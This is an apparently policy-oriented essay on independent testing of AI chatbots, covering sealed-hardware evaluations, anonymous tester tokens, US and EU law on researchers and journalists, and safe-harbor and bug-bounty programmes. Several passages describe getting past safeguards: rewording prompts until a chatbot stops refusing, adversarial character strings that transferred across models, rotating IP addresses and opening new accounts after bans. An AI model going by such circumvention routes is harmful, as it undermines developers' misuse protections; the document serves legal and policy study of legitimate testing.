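Each side may also want to hide some of its code, but hidden code could copy the other side's secrets out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side black out parts of its code, while the software checks that those parts use only approved operations that can't send data anywhere. For example, a blacked-out line can multiply two tables of numbers but can't open an internet connection.

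In the main trial, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used unpublished questions from a safety benchmark by MLCommons, an industry group. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had seen them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. The researchers don't report how well the model did, since the aim was to show that the method works.

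It worked, with some important gaps. Google didn't have time to rewrite all of its software to use only open, approved operations, so AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect everything. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild every piece of the system from its source code to confirm the fingerprints.

A bigger weakness in this trial was that Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that checked the chip's reports. Half of the 30 researchers were also affiliated with Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them. Running the same test on another company's cloud would give AVERI more independent protection.

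In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD machines. The attacker needs physical access to the hardware, which a cloud company has in its own building.

Even so, this was a large step from the first trial. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used an enclave run by the non-profit OpenMined. They tested GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, on biology questions that were also public. Trask and colleagues add that the trial used only five of these questions. It took less than two hours.

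Computing power is a smaller obstacle to wider use than legal agreements and code reviews, which Trask and colleagues say now take the most effort. They put the extra computing below 5%. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that all the parties have to be online at the same time. The Gemini trial also used a small model that ran on a single graphics chip, and the largest models would need many connected enclaves.

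An enclave can prove which model ran inside it, but not that the public gets the same model. Google knew that AVERI was testing and supplied the model. A less honest developer in the same position could supply a specially prepared one. To rule this out, the developer would have to publish the model's fingerprint and serve ordinary customers from enclaves that report the same fingerprint. Cai and colleagues point out that this kind of proof depends on providers choosing to adopt it.

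The reporter couldn't use an enclave without telling OpenAI about her test. This sealed hardware suits cases where the developer already knows who the evaluator is but mustn't see the questions. For announced tests, it can solve much of the mutual privacy problem that Bucknall and colleagues describe.

### Does anonymity shelter attackers?

Anything that stops a developer from recognising a tester also stops it from recognising an attacker. This matters most for misuse spread over many accounts, which Anthropic keeps logs partly to detect. OpenAI also worries about people who coordinate several accounts or disguise threats as routine research. Someone with a supply of untraceable tokens could use each one to ask a single harmless-looking question, and the developer could not connect the questions.

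Blind-signed tokens could make attackers harder to catch, even though attackers can already open false accounts. Anthropic caught the people copying Claude by linking their accounts to one another, and the tokens are meant to remove such links.

A go-between doesn't have to switch off the developer's other protections, though. A filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon can work without the requester's identity. The developer does lose the ability to see a pattern across requests, and it matters how much of that ability a go-between can restore.

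**Vouching** makes it harder for attackers to get tokens. It needs to require more than a university email address, since fraudsters have often exploited educational accounts. But stricter checks exclude more honest people, such as freelancers and researchers in countries without a participating university. Vouching also doesn't prevent an attacker from stealing a genuine researcher's tokens.

**Spending limits** work well against large-scale copying. If each tester could send 1,000 prompts a month, DeepSeek's campaign would have used up the monthly allowance of about 150 testers. The limits do much less to stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer. GAO's entire ChatGPT test, with 325 responses, would have fitted within one tester's monthly allowance.

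A lower limit would also stop useful research. Suppose one attempt in 500 gets past a safeguard. The chance of at least one success is about 8% with 40 prompts and about 86% with 1,000. A researcher needs thousands of attempts to measure how often the safeguard fails, so any limit low enough to hinder an attacker would hinder the researcher even more.

**Revocable credentials** let a go-between cut off someone who misuses the system without revealing her name. In the simplest version, each tester has a fixed code number that the developer can report, but that number also lets the developer link all her messages. Cryptographers have designed credentials that avoid this by letting a user prove that none of the reported messages came from her, without revealing which messages are hers.

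Somebody also has to decide what counts as misuse. If OpenAI could revoke the reporter's credential itself, it could punish her without knowing who she was. An independent body should review the messages before anyone revokes a credential, and the developer should be free to block individual prompts in the meantime.

**Unmasking by a third party** would let investigators find a serious attacker afterwards. This requires a group signature instead of a blind signature, because nobody can trace a blindly signed token. With a group signature, each message carries proof that some member of the group sent it, and only the holder of a special key can find out which one. The key can be split among, for example, a university, a press freedom organisation and a retired judge, so that two of the three must agree to use it.

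This deters attackers who fear being caught, but it comes too late to stop an attack. It also creates a record from which a company in a lawsuit could demand a tester's name, much as OpenAI subpoenaed its critics' records. A university that used only blind signatures could hand over its list of testers, but couldn't say which of them had sent a particular message.

How anonymous a tester should be depends on the subject of the test. Forty messages from an imaginary teenager, or thirty questions about false news stories, would give an attacker very little, so vouching and a modest spending limit should be enough. When a test checks whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks, the answers could be dangerous and the tester may need thousands of attempts, so the developer has a good reason to know who is asking. Sealed hardware can still keep the developer from reading the questions.

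## What does existing law do for security researchers, AI testers and journalists?

In the United States, a reporter who poses as a teenager to test ChatGPT is unlikely to be committing a federal crime if she opens her own account and doesn't break into anything. But OpenAI can close the account, sue her for breaking its terms of use and read its log of her messages. Most laws that protect researchers and journalists limit what police and prosecutors can do to them, and do much less to restrain companies.

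### What the reporter agrees to when she signs up

The reporter accepts a contract when she opens an account. OpenAI's terms of use require accurate registration details and forbid users from bypassing its safeguards or its rate limits, which cap the number of requests a user can send in a given period. She breaches the terms if she gives a false date of birth, and OpenAI could accuse her of bypassing its safeguards if she keeps rewording a message until the chatbot stops refusing. Services also commonly forbid banned users from opening new accounts, so if she is banned during a test, she may not be able to finish it without another breach.

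Some software contracts forbid customers from publishing test results. In the early 1980s, David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, ran speed tests in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then banned its customers from publishing benchmarks without permission, and other companies copied the ban.

In the US, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids any term in a standard contract that stops an individual from publishing a review or performance assessment of a product. OpenAI therefore couldn't use such a term to stop the reporter from publishing the chatbot's responses. But the act doesn't excuse the false details she used to sign up, and it may not help if her newspaper opened the account in its own name.

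A company that sues for breach of contract normally has to show that the breach cost it money. Forty messages cost OpenAI almost nothing. An article that drives customers away could cost it a great deal, but US courts are reluctant to make a journalist pay for that kind of loss unless the article was false. In 1992, two ABC reporters lied on job applications to get work at Food Lion, a supermarket chain, and secretly filmed how staff handled meat. Food Lion sued over the deception but not for defamation, and a jury awarded it more than $5.5 million. An appeals court cut this to $2 in 1999, though ABC still had to pay for years of litigation. The court ruled that Food Lion couldn't recover losses caused by the broadcast without meeting the much stricter standard for defamation.

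When Judge Breyer dismissed X's case against the campaign group CCDH, he relied partly on a California law that lets courts quickly end lawsuits aimed at public debate. A defendant who wins this way can recover legal costs. The protection depends on where the company sues. Texas has a similar law, but federal courts there don't apply it, and X sued Media Matters in one of them.

Companies are more likely to win against people who use false accounts to take data for profit. In 2022, a federal judge found that hiQ Labs, which sold analysis of copied LinkedIn profiles, had broken LinkedIn's terms, partly because its contractors had used fake accounts. hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment. Publishing a newspaper article is very different from hiQ's business, but the ruling confirms that using a false account can be a breach of contract.

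### When does breaking the rules become hacking?

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986. The act makes it a crime to get information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. A company can also sue under it, usually if the offence costs the company at least $5,000 in a year. For decades, judges disagreed about whether someone who broke a website's rules had exceeded their access. On the broadest reading, lying about one's age on a dating site could be a federal crime.

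In 2016, a group of researchers asked a court to rule, before anyone charged them, on whether breaking a website's terms of service is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Two of them, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove of Northeastern University, planned to test recruitment websites for discrimination by posting fictional jobs and creating fictional applicants, although the sites banned false information. In March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, Judge John Bates ruled that merely breaking a consumer website's terms isn't a crime under the act.

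That case is very close to the reporter's, since it concerned false accounts created to study an algorithm. But the ruling came from a single trial judge, so other judges don't have to follow it, and it concerned only criminal charges. The recruitment sites could still have closed the accounts or sued for breach of contract.

The Supreme Court narrowed the act in June 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he hadn't exceeded his access. The act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not people who use permitted access for a bad reason. The Court compared the test to asking whether a gate is up or down.

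Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down" test, ChatGPT is accessible to any adult who opens an account, whatever their reasons. But in a footnote, the Court left undecided whether a contract can bar access or only a technical barrier can.

Ignoring a personal ban is legally riskier than breaking a general rule. In 2016, a federal appeals court in California ruled that Power Ventures, a social media company, had broken the act by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP address. The ruling came before *Van Buren*, so a court might decide differently today. Still, Boucher, the artist whom Midjourney banned, has some reason to fear that opening a second account could be illegal.

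Security researchers gained more protection in 2022, when the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring charges under the act for "good faith" security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy covers people who look for security flaws in a way designed to avoid harm and who use what they find mainly to make products safer. It also directs prosecutors not to charge someone merely for breaking the terms of a service open to the public, for example by creating fictional accounts on hiring and housing websites.

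The second part is more useful to the reporter, because a chatbot's bad advice to a teenager isn't a security flaw in the usual sense. HackerOne (2025), a company that runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, complained that the policy doesn't explicitly cover testing AI for harms unrelated to security. HackerOne's *Public Policy* page shows that the company had asked the department in April 2024 to protect such testing.

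The policy binds only federal prosecutors, and a later attorney general could withdraw it. States have their own computer crime laws. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing, and the company may try to reach the $5,000 threshold by counting what it spent investigating the tester.

### The ban on picking digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, bans people from bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. According to a law firm's guide, *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), the ban can apply even when what the person does next is legal. Someone who bypasses the lock on a car's software to look for a safety flaw could therefore break the law without copying anything illegally.

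Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his team took up a music industry group's public challenge to defeat its new copy protection. In 2001, when they prepared to present their methods at a conference, the recording industry's trade association warned them that they could face action under the DMCA. They withdrew the paper and went to court. The association then said it had never intended to sue, and the team presented the work a few months later.

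Every three years, on the Copyright Office's advice, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban. Security researchers won one in 2015 and persuaded the Office to widen it in 2018. They may now bypass the locks on devices they have lawfully acquired, or on someone else's computer system if its owner or operator agrees. Because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, the exemption is almost useless for testing it without OpenAI's consent. The exemption also applies only to section 1201, so a researcher who relies on it can still face a contract claim or lose an account.

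### Why AI testers asked for their own exemption

For the 2024 round, a petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption covering research into bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics including Longpre supported him and asked to broaden the exemption to "trustworthiness" research, meaning tests for bias, discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful output. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sets out the arguments on both sides.

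The supporters said researchers were abandoning projects because they feared lawsuits and suspensions. They argued that the law protected people who look for security flaws in a system but not those who look for bias in it. They said testers might have to get around account requirements, rate limits and the model's safeguards.

The opponents were mostly trade groups from the entertainment and software industries. The bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs pointed out that manufacturers were adding AI to disc players and televisions, and feared that an exemption for any device containing AI would help people break that protection. Other opponents thought it was too early to make rules for such a new technology, or that Congress should make them.

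The opponents' best argument was that section 1201 wasn't what stopped the research. A lawyer for one coalition, Joint Creators II, told the hearing that "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations". Even the academics among the supporters had written that the risk of losing an account could by itself put researchers off.

The Office dealt with the worry about disc players by considering only AI systems that people use over the internet, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. It found that the testers' use of any copyrighted material was probably legal. But it recommended refusing the exemption because the testers hadn't shown they needed one.

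A password or API key controls access, so breaking into an account could violate section 1201. But the researchers described opening new accounts with working passwords, sometimes with a different credit card and phone number, or borrowing a colleague's account. Most trial courts that had considered the question had held that using a valid password without permission isn't circumvention, because the person enters the password the system requires, even if she isn't supposed to have it.

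A rate limit only requires the user to send fewer requests, whereas a lock requires her to supply something, such as a code. A script that waits a little longer after each error message stays within the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to write one. The Copyright Office thought that switching between IP addresses, as some testers do, probably wasn't circumvention either, but it had little evidence.

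Developers filter prompts and answers, add hidden instructions and train the model to refuse some requests. The Office reasoned that none of these safeguards works like a lock, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through. It also found no evidence that the system processes jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get forbidden answers, differently from other prompts. The closest thing to lock-picking in the evidence was adding a string of apparently random characters to a request, and the Office doubted that even this would count.

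The Office also wanted proof that section 1201's ban had stopped someone. One research team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment because repeated jailbreak attempts got its accounts suspended. The Office accepted that this hindered the research, but nothing suggested the team would have bypassed the suspensions without section 1201.

It made a similar point about Southen, the concept artist, who had finished his project by opening two more accounts after Midjourney banned him. His persistence is weak evidence about other people, since a researcher who gave up after the first ban would have had no finished project to cite. But the law put the burden of proof on the supporters, and they hadn't found enough researchers who had given up.

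Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office, suggested legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with the problem. Her recommendation differed from that of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which she had to consult. HackerOne reports that the Justice Department had also supported exemptions for people who test generative AI for bias. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the refusal was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

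The testers lost, but the reason helped them, because the Office had concluded that section 1201 doesn't prohibit most of what they do. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* welcomed the lower legal risk but said the ruling fell short of full protection. A judge could still disagree with the Office, which based its view on a thin record. The Office added that its finding about new accounts was "not an approval of this conduct". A reporter who opens a second account after being banned is probably safe under section 1201, but she may still have broken her contract and could face more legal risk under the CFAA.

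In the next round, now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office announced on 28 October 2026 that it planned to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Gayed (2026) reports in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* that the security research exemption is among those the Office intends to keep.

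The Office has also opened ten classes of new, expanded or disputed exemptions for comment, and none of the six that Gayed names concerns AI testing. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026 and opponents' on 22 February 2027. Anyone who asked again for an AI testing exemption would have to show that section 1201 itself blocks the research, which the 2024 group couldn't do.

### Portugal's protection for security researchers

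Portugal has gone further than the US by changing its criminal law. Since a decree of December 2025, someone who accesses a computer system without permission in order to find a security flaw doesn't commit a punishable offence if she meets strict conditions. She may do only what is needed to find the flaw, can't disrupt the service, and can't earn anything from the work beyond her normal pay. She must also report the flaw immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and delete any data she obtained within ten days of the flaw being fixed.

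This is firmer than the American policy because a new attorney general can't withdraw the decree on their own. But its conditions suit a researcher who wants a company to fix a flaw, not a reporter who wants to know how the company treats the public. If the reporter had to tell OpenAI about the first alarming answer immediately, the company could patch the flaw before she sent the other messages. The decree also rules out social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. It is unclear whether posing as a teenager to a chatbot counts as tricking a person.

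### Press laws mainly restrain the state

The oldest protection for journalists covers the names of their sources. The US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) that the Constitution doesn't let a reporter refuse to testify before a grand jury. Nearly every state has since given journalists some right to keep sources confidential, through a shield law or court rulings that recognize a reporter's privilege. Congress has never passed a shield law.

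A shield law could help the reporter if OpenAI sued her and asked the court to order her to disclose her notes or the name of an employee who had helped her. This is one of the few ways press law can restrain a company. But a shield law works by limiting what a court can make her disclose, and OpenAI doesn't need a court order to look at records it already has.

The Privacy Protection Act of 1980 is even more clearly aimed at the government. Police had searched the offices of the Stanford Daily, a student newspaper, for photographs of a violent demonstration, and in 1978 the Supreme Court allowed such searches. Congress responded by banning most government searches for journalists' unpublished material in criminal investigations. The ban has exceptions, for example when the police think the journalist has committed a crime related to the material, or when someone's life is at risk. The act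 doesn't apply to a private company that reads its own files.

Existing law may not protect a reporter's chats from the government, because OpenAI holds them. In May 2013, the Associated Press learned that the Justice Department had secretly obtained records of calls made the year before on more than 20 of the news agency's telephone lines, without giving it a chance to object first. The department later restricted such demands but withdrew many of the restrictions in 2025. Investigators looking for a leaker could similarly ask OpenAI for a reporter's chats without telling her.

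Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied in full since August 2025, is broader. EU governments may not force journalists to reveal their sources, and may not search journalists or put spyware on their devices to find those sources. The same protection covers people who might know a journalist's sources because of their regular or professional ties to her. A government can make an exception only if its law allows it, the public interest in that case outweighs the harm, and a judge or another independent authority agrees, normally in advance. But these bans apply to the member states, so an AI developer would not breach them by searching its logs to find out who had been talking to a reporter.

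The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 makes it a crime to break into a service and read messages kept there, and limits when some providers can pass them on. It has a similar gap because it exempts access by the company that provides the service.

### What data-protection law adds

Data-protection law applies to companies as well as governments, so it comes closest to limiting what a developer can do with its own logs. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to use someone's personal data, has to tell that person what the data will be used for, and can't later use it for an incompatible purpose.

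A developer has a good legal reason to search its logs for fraud or dangerous requests, because it has a legitimate interest in preventing misuse. It would have a much harder time justifying a search for a reporter's name so that its press office could prepare for her article. The company would have to show that its interest outweighed hers, and identifying a critic is a weak reason to override someone's privacy. ByteDance's search for reporters' sources would fail this test. Some investigations would fall between these cases. For example, a reporter who gets past a safeguard has given the company a genuine reason to look at her account.

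A reporter can't easily enforce these rules if she doesn't know that anyone has looked at her data. She can ask the company for a copy of it, and a June 2023 ruling by the EU's highest court makes such requests more useful. A man who had been both an employee and a customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S asked who had looked at his records. The court ruled that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches, but usually not to the employees' names. A reporter could make the same request after publishing her article. If the response showed that the company had opened her file three times in the week before publication, and gave the purpose as "communications", she would have a strong complaint and might write about it.

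The GDPR can also help someone who has lost an account. It restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, and usually gives that person the right to have a human review them. In July 2024, an Amsterdam court applied this to X, whose automated system had made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, harder to find. The court ruled that X had to explain the decision properly. A tester banned by a filter could make a similar argument, but a company could avoid it by having an employee actually make the decision to ban her.

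The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind, so the reporter would often depend on what the company had promised. In 2014, BuzzFeed reported that an Uber manager had used an internal tool called God View to look up one of its journalists' trips without her permission. Uber then said it closely monitored employees' access to such data. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, acted in 2017 because it found Uber hadn't kept up this monitoring. Uber had to accept outside privacy audits for 20 years but paid no fine. The FTC would have had a weaker case if Uber had never made the promise. It would also find it harder to enforce a broadly worded promise such as OpenAI's, which lets the company use ChatGPT data to improve its services.

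Searching a company's own logs has led to at least one prison sentence. In 2008, Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest phone company, admitted that its security staff had searched call records to find out which of its directors were talking to journalists. A court in Bonn sentenced Klaus Trzeschan, a former security manager, to three and a half years in prison in 2010. German law requires phone companies to keep customers' calls secret and lets their staff look at the records only for limited purposes. That duty would be hard to apply to a chatbot, because a phone company carries messages between other people, while the reporter sends hers to OpenAI's own product and expects it to process them.

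### Whistleblower laws stop at the workplace

Laws against retaliation mostly protect workers, because an employer can take away their income. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, bars the developers it covers from punishing employees who work on serious safety risks and report a grave danger. It doesn't protect journalists or customers. Under ordinary contract law, a company can usually stop serving a customer for criticising it if its terms allow that.

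The EU's whistleblower directive goes somewhat further, protecting people who learn of certain kinds of lawbreaking through their work, including contractors and the self-employed. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It forbids retaliation such as cancelling a contract for services, so it might protect a freelance evaluator working for OpenAI who reported a breach to the authorities. It probably wouldn't protect the reporter, because she works for a newspaper and is only a customer of OpenAI.

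The directive could protect an OpenAI employee who revealed that colleagues had illegally searched the logs for the reporter's name, because it also covers breaches of privacy law. But he would normally have to report it to the authorities first. If he went straight to the reporter, he would usually be protected only if there was an urgent danger to the public, or if he had good reason to think that the authorities would punish him or do nothing.

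## What would a safe harbor promise, and who offers one?

Since the law leaves so much to the developer, OpenAI could protect the reporter by promising not to sue her or close her account. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for both promises in an open letter and a paper. Several developers now promise not to sue people who look for security bugs, but they mostly leave out people who test how a model behaves. Promises not to close accounts are much rarer.

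### The legal promise and the account promise

Longpre and colleagues drafted wording for companies to adopt. Under the legal promise, a company wouldn't sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for reporting problems. Longpre and colleagues take their definition of good faith from the Justice Department's 2022 policy and extend it beyond security flaws.

The company would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and give up any claim that the tester had bypassed a digital lock. It would also waive any terms that forbid the research. This waiver would help the reporter most, because her main legal risk is a claim that she broke OpenAI's terms. If someone else sued her over the research, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

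A company can waive only its own claims. In some countries, generating certain images is a crime, even as a test, and OpenAI can't exempt anyone from those laws. Longpre and colleagues want governments to separately protect good-faith testers from prosecution.

Under the account promise, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise good-faith testers' accounts. It would reinstate anyone it had penalised by mistake and offer an open appeals process. It also couldn't limit research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests. A filter could still suspend the reporter halfway through her forty messages, but OpenAI would then have to reinstate her account.

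In return, testers would have to:

- test only the systems that the company's policy covers
- report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
- avoid disrupting the service or harming its users
- stay away from other people's data, and stop, report it and delete their copies if they come across any

The research could cover any model behaviour, including behaviour the company's usage policy forbids. Most security programmes are much narrower and deal with problems such as a stranger getting into someone's account.

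Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition was that the company shouldn't have the only say on whether a tester acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision. A company with that power could read a damaging article, decide that its writer had acted in bad faith and sue her despite the safe harbor. Under the 2024 proposal, she could defend her conduct in court.

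### Vetting beforehand or an appeal afterwards

A promise not to suspend researchers' accounts is harder to keep than a promise not to sue them, because a filter can't distinguish a researcher from an attacker. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with this.

A company could let universities, public bodies or non-profits decide who gets research access. Each organisation would have its own API keys, authorise its own researchers and be responsible for any misuse. Longpre and colleagues propose starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that shares computing power and other resources with researchers. They note that the University of Michigan has already acted as a go-between for research on Meta's user data.

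If a company won't hand over that decision, it could instead commit to a fair appeal, ideally with an independent reviewer. It would publish its criteria, answer within a set time and give reasons.

In an appendix, Longpre and colleagues combine the two:

1. The researcher registers before she starts. She gives the company her name, API key, affiliation, fellow investigators, topics and timetable.
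2. If a filter flags her account, the company looks for her registration. If there isn't one, it can suspend her.
3. If she has registered, the company checks that she belongs to a recognised research institution, that the flagged messages fit her plan and that she has followed the rules on reporting flaws.
4. If the company still has concerns, it can suspend her, but it has to explain why to her institution or supervisor.
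5. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

A month is a long time for a newspaper to wait. The model may also change during the appeal, so a researcher who wins could still be unable to finish the same test.

### The 2025 proposal on reporting flaws

Many of the same researchers published a follow-up in 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They kept the legal safe harbor and added a system for handling what testers find.

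They proposed a standard report form so that a developer could reproduce a problem and judge how serious it was without a long exchange of emails. The form records details such as the system version, what happened, which policy it violated and who might be affected. They also wanted developers' reporting programmes to cover a wide range of flaws, including harmful behaviour that isn't a security bug.

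Their largest addition was a centre to pass reports between companies. A flaw in one model often exists in others. In 2023, for example, researchers used open models to find strings of odd characters that made the models answer forbidden questions. Some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. Someone who finds such a flaw today may have to contact each developer separately, under different rules.

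Software security already has a similar intermediary, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports between researchers and software companies since 1988. It normally publishes a flaw after 45 days, whether or not the company has fixed it, and people who report flaws can ask it to withhold their names. An AI centre with those rules would protect a tester from a company that delays approving publication indefinitely. But it would also send her questions to several developers at once, and each could then correct its model's answers to those questions.

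### What developers promise now

None of the seven developers Longpre and colleagues compared in early 2024 offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. The rules large developers have published since still mostly concern security.

| Developer | Promise not to sue | Promise not to suspend | Model behaviour covered | Approval before testing | Publishing |
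|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and, since 2024, some academic safety research | None in its 2026 safety programme | Some risks; jailbreaks only in private campaigns | Testers apply | Coordinated with OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Yes, if Anthropic decides the tester acted in good faith | None | No; testers can report problems by email | No, but testers must identify themselves | After written confirmation |
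| Google | None in 2024 | Unclear | No jailbreaks or alignment problems | No | Unclear |
| Meta | Yes, for security research | Unclear | Only privacy and security flaws, such as leaked training data | No | Under Meta's disclosure policy |
| xAI | None | None | No; testers can report problems by email | No | After the report closes |

OpenAI widened its legal promise to include "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal. Longpre and colleagues thought it was unclear what this covered. The word "academic" would make it hard for a newspaper reporter to claim the protection.

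In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) also launched a programme that rewards reports of AI safety problems. For example, it covers hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time, and answers that reveal confidential information about a model's reasoning. OpenAI was sending users warnings about the latter subject in 2024.

OpenAI's programme excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns that researchers apply to join. OpenAI may consider other flaws that lead directly to user harm if there is a specific way to fix them. The reporter's findings might qualify, but she would have to submit them to find out. The programme's announcement contains no promise about lawsuits or accounts.

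OpenAI also runs a network of outside testers that it selects and commissions. Some work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

In its security rules, updated in May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, but it decides what counts as good faith "in our sole determination". Longpre and colleagues had criticised this kind of wording two years earlier. The programme doesn't cover jailbreaks, harmful content or false answers. Anthropic gives an email address for reporting them, but doesn't clearly extend its legal promise to people who report problems there.

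Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks in separate programmes, at first only from invited researchers and later from people who applied. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, which reliably gets past a model's safeguards on many topics. That programme tested an unreleased system and started with past participants, so it didn't help anyone investigating the public chatbot uninvited.

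Google left jailbreaks and alignment problems out of the AI reward programme it announced in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company encourages people to report them but doesn't think a reward programme is the right way to handle them.

Meta's programme accepts reports about its language models if the reports show a privacy or security problem. Its terms include "Safe Harbor Provisions", but a tester can lose that protection by continuing to look at someone else's data after coming across it.

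SpaceXAI's rules for Grok appear under the names X and xAI. X forbids testers to publish until it closes their report. xAI tells testers that they take part at their own risk. It also limits what they can recover to $200, even if the company breaks the programme's terms, so a tester who lost a $500 credit balance would still be short at least $300 if she won her claim.

A Chinese developer would have less freedom to let testers publish. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have generally barred people from publishing details of a security flaw before the company has a fix. They also restrict sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The rules were written for software and network equipment, and it's unclear how far they would apply to a chatbot's bad advice.

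Companies have a reasonable case for not paying for every bad answer. According to Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025), the company paid for nearly 600 of the nearly 10,000 reports it received in 2024. It would probably get far more reports if it paid for anything objectionable that a chatbot wrote. But a company can refuse to pay for a jailbreak and still promise not to sue the person who found it. Most of these companies cover both in the same policy, so testers whose findings don't qualify for a reward may also lose the legal protection.

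### HackerOne's template

HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for other companies, published a standard promise for AI research, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue or report good-faith testers, even for getting past the system's safeguards. The company also gives the research a limited exemption from its terms and helps the tester if someone else sues. The statement covers any "unintended outcome", so it applies to model behaviour as well as security.

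HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* advises companies not to decide on their own whether research was in good faith. If the company and the tester disagree, they should look to accepted practice in the field. That is better for testers than letting the company decide alone, but HackerOne doesn't provide a judge to settle the disagreement.

The template doesn't mention suspensions. A tester could argue that a company can't ban her under a rule it has waived, but the company could reply that it promised only not to sue. The promise covers only research that the tester reports to the company while its programme is running.

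HackerOne gives new customers its older safe harbor for security research by default, but they have to opt in to the AI version. HackerOne (2026) named no adopters at the launch. It listed Anthropic among its customers, which shows that Anthropic uses the platform but not that it adopted the AI safe harbor. Four months later, Anthropic published rules on the platform that contain its own, narrower promise.

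### Do Europe or the United States protect uninvited testers?

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains something close to both promises Longpre and colleagues wanted. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate legally or technically against those evaluators for testing or publishing.

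They also agree not to train on the evaluators' questions and answers without permission. They can't delay publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would worsen a serious risk. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse personal data or threaten the company with what they find.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter, while Meta refused to sign the code. But these protections are only for evaluators whose applications the company accepts, so they don't cover a reporter who opens an ordinary account.

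Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) asked the US Congress in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* to protect AI testers through the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill about researchers' access to social media companies. Senators introduced the bill in 2022, but Congress hasn't passed it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University had already proposed a law for social media that would suit the reporter better than most of the AI proposals. It would protect journalists as well as academics and cover accounts opened for research. Protection would depend on how people did the work, such as whether they safeguarded users' privacy, and not on who employed them.

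State laws on advanced AI don't offer outside testers and journalists a safe harbor. California's law protects only developers' employees, and New York's, signed in December 2025, covers developers' safety plans and incident reports.

### A reporter with a false name

Suppose the reporter signs up to ChatGPT under a false name, sends her forty messages as a fifteen-year-old and publishes without telling OpenAI first.

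The 2024 proposal would cover the journalist's subject but not the journalist herself. She loses the legal promise because she published without reporting the flaw, and OpenAI could suspend her account because she didn't register. Even if she had been willing, she would have had trouble registering, because a newspaper isn't a recognised research institution and the chat app doesn't give her an API key to put on the form.

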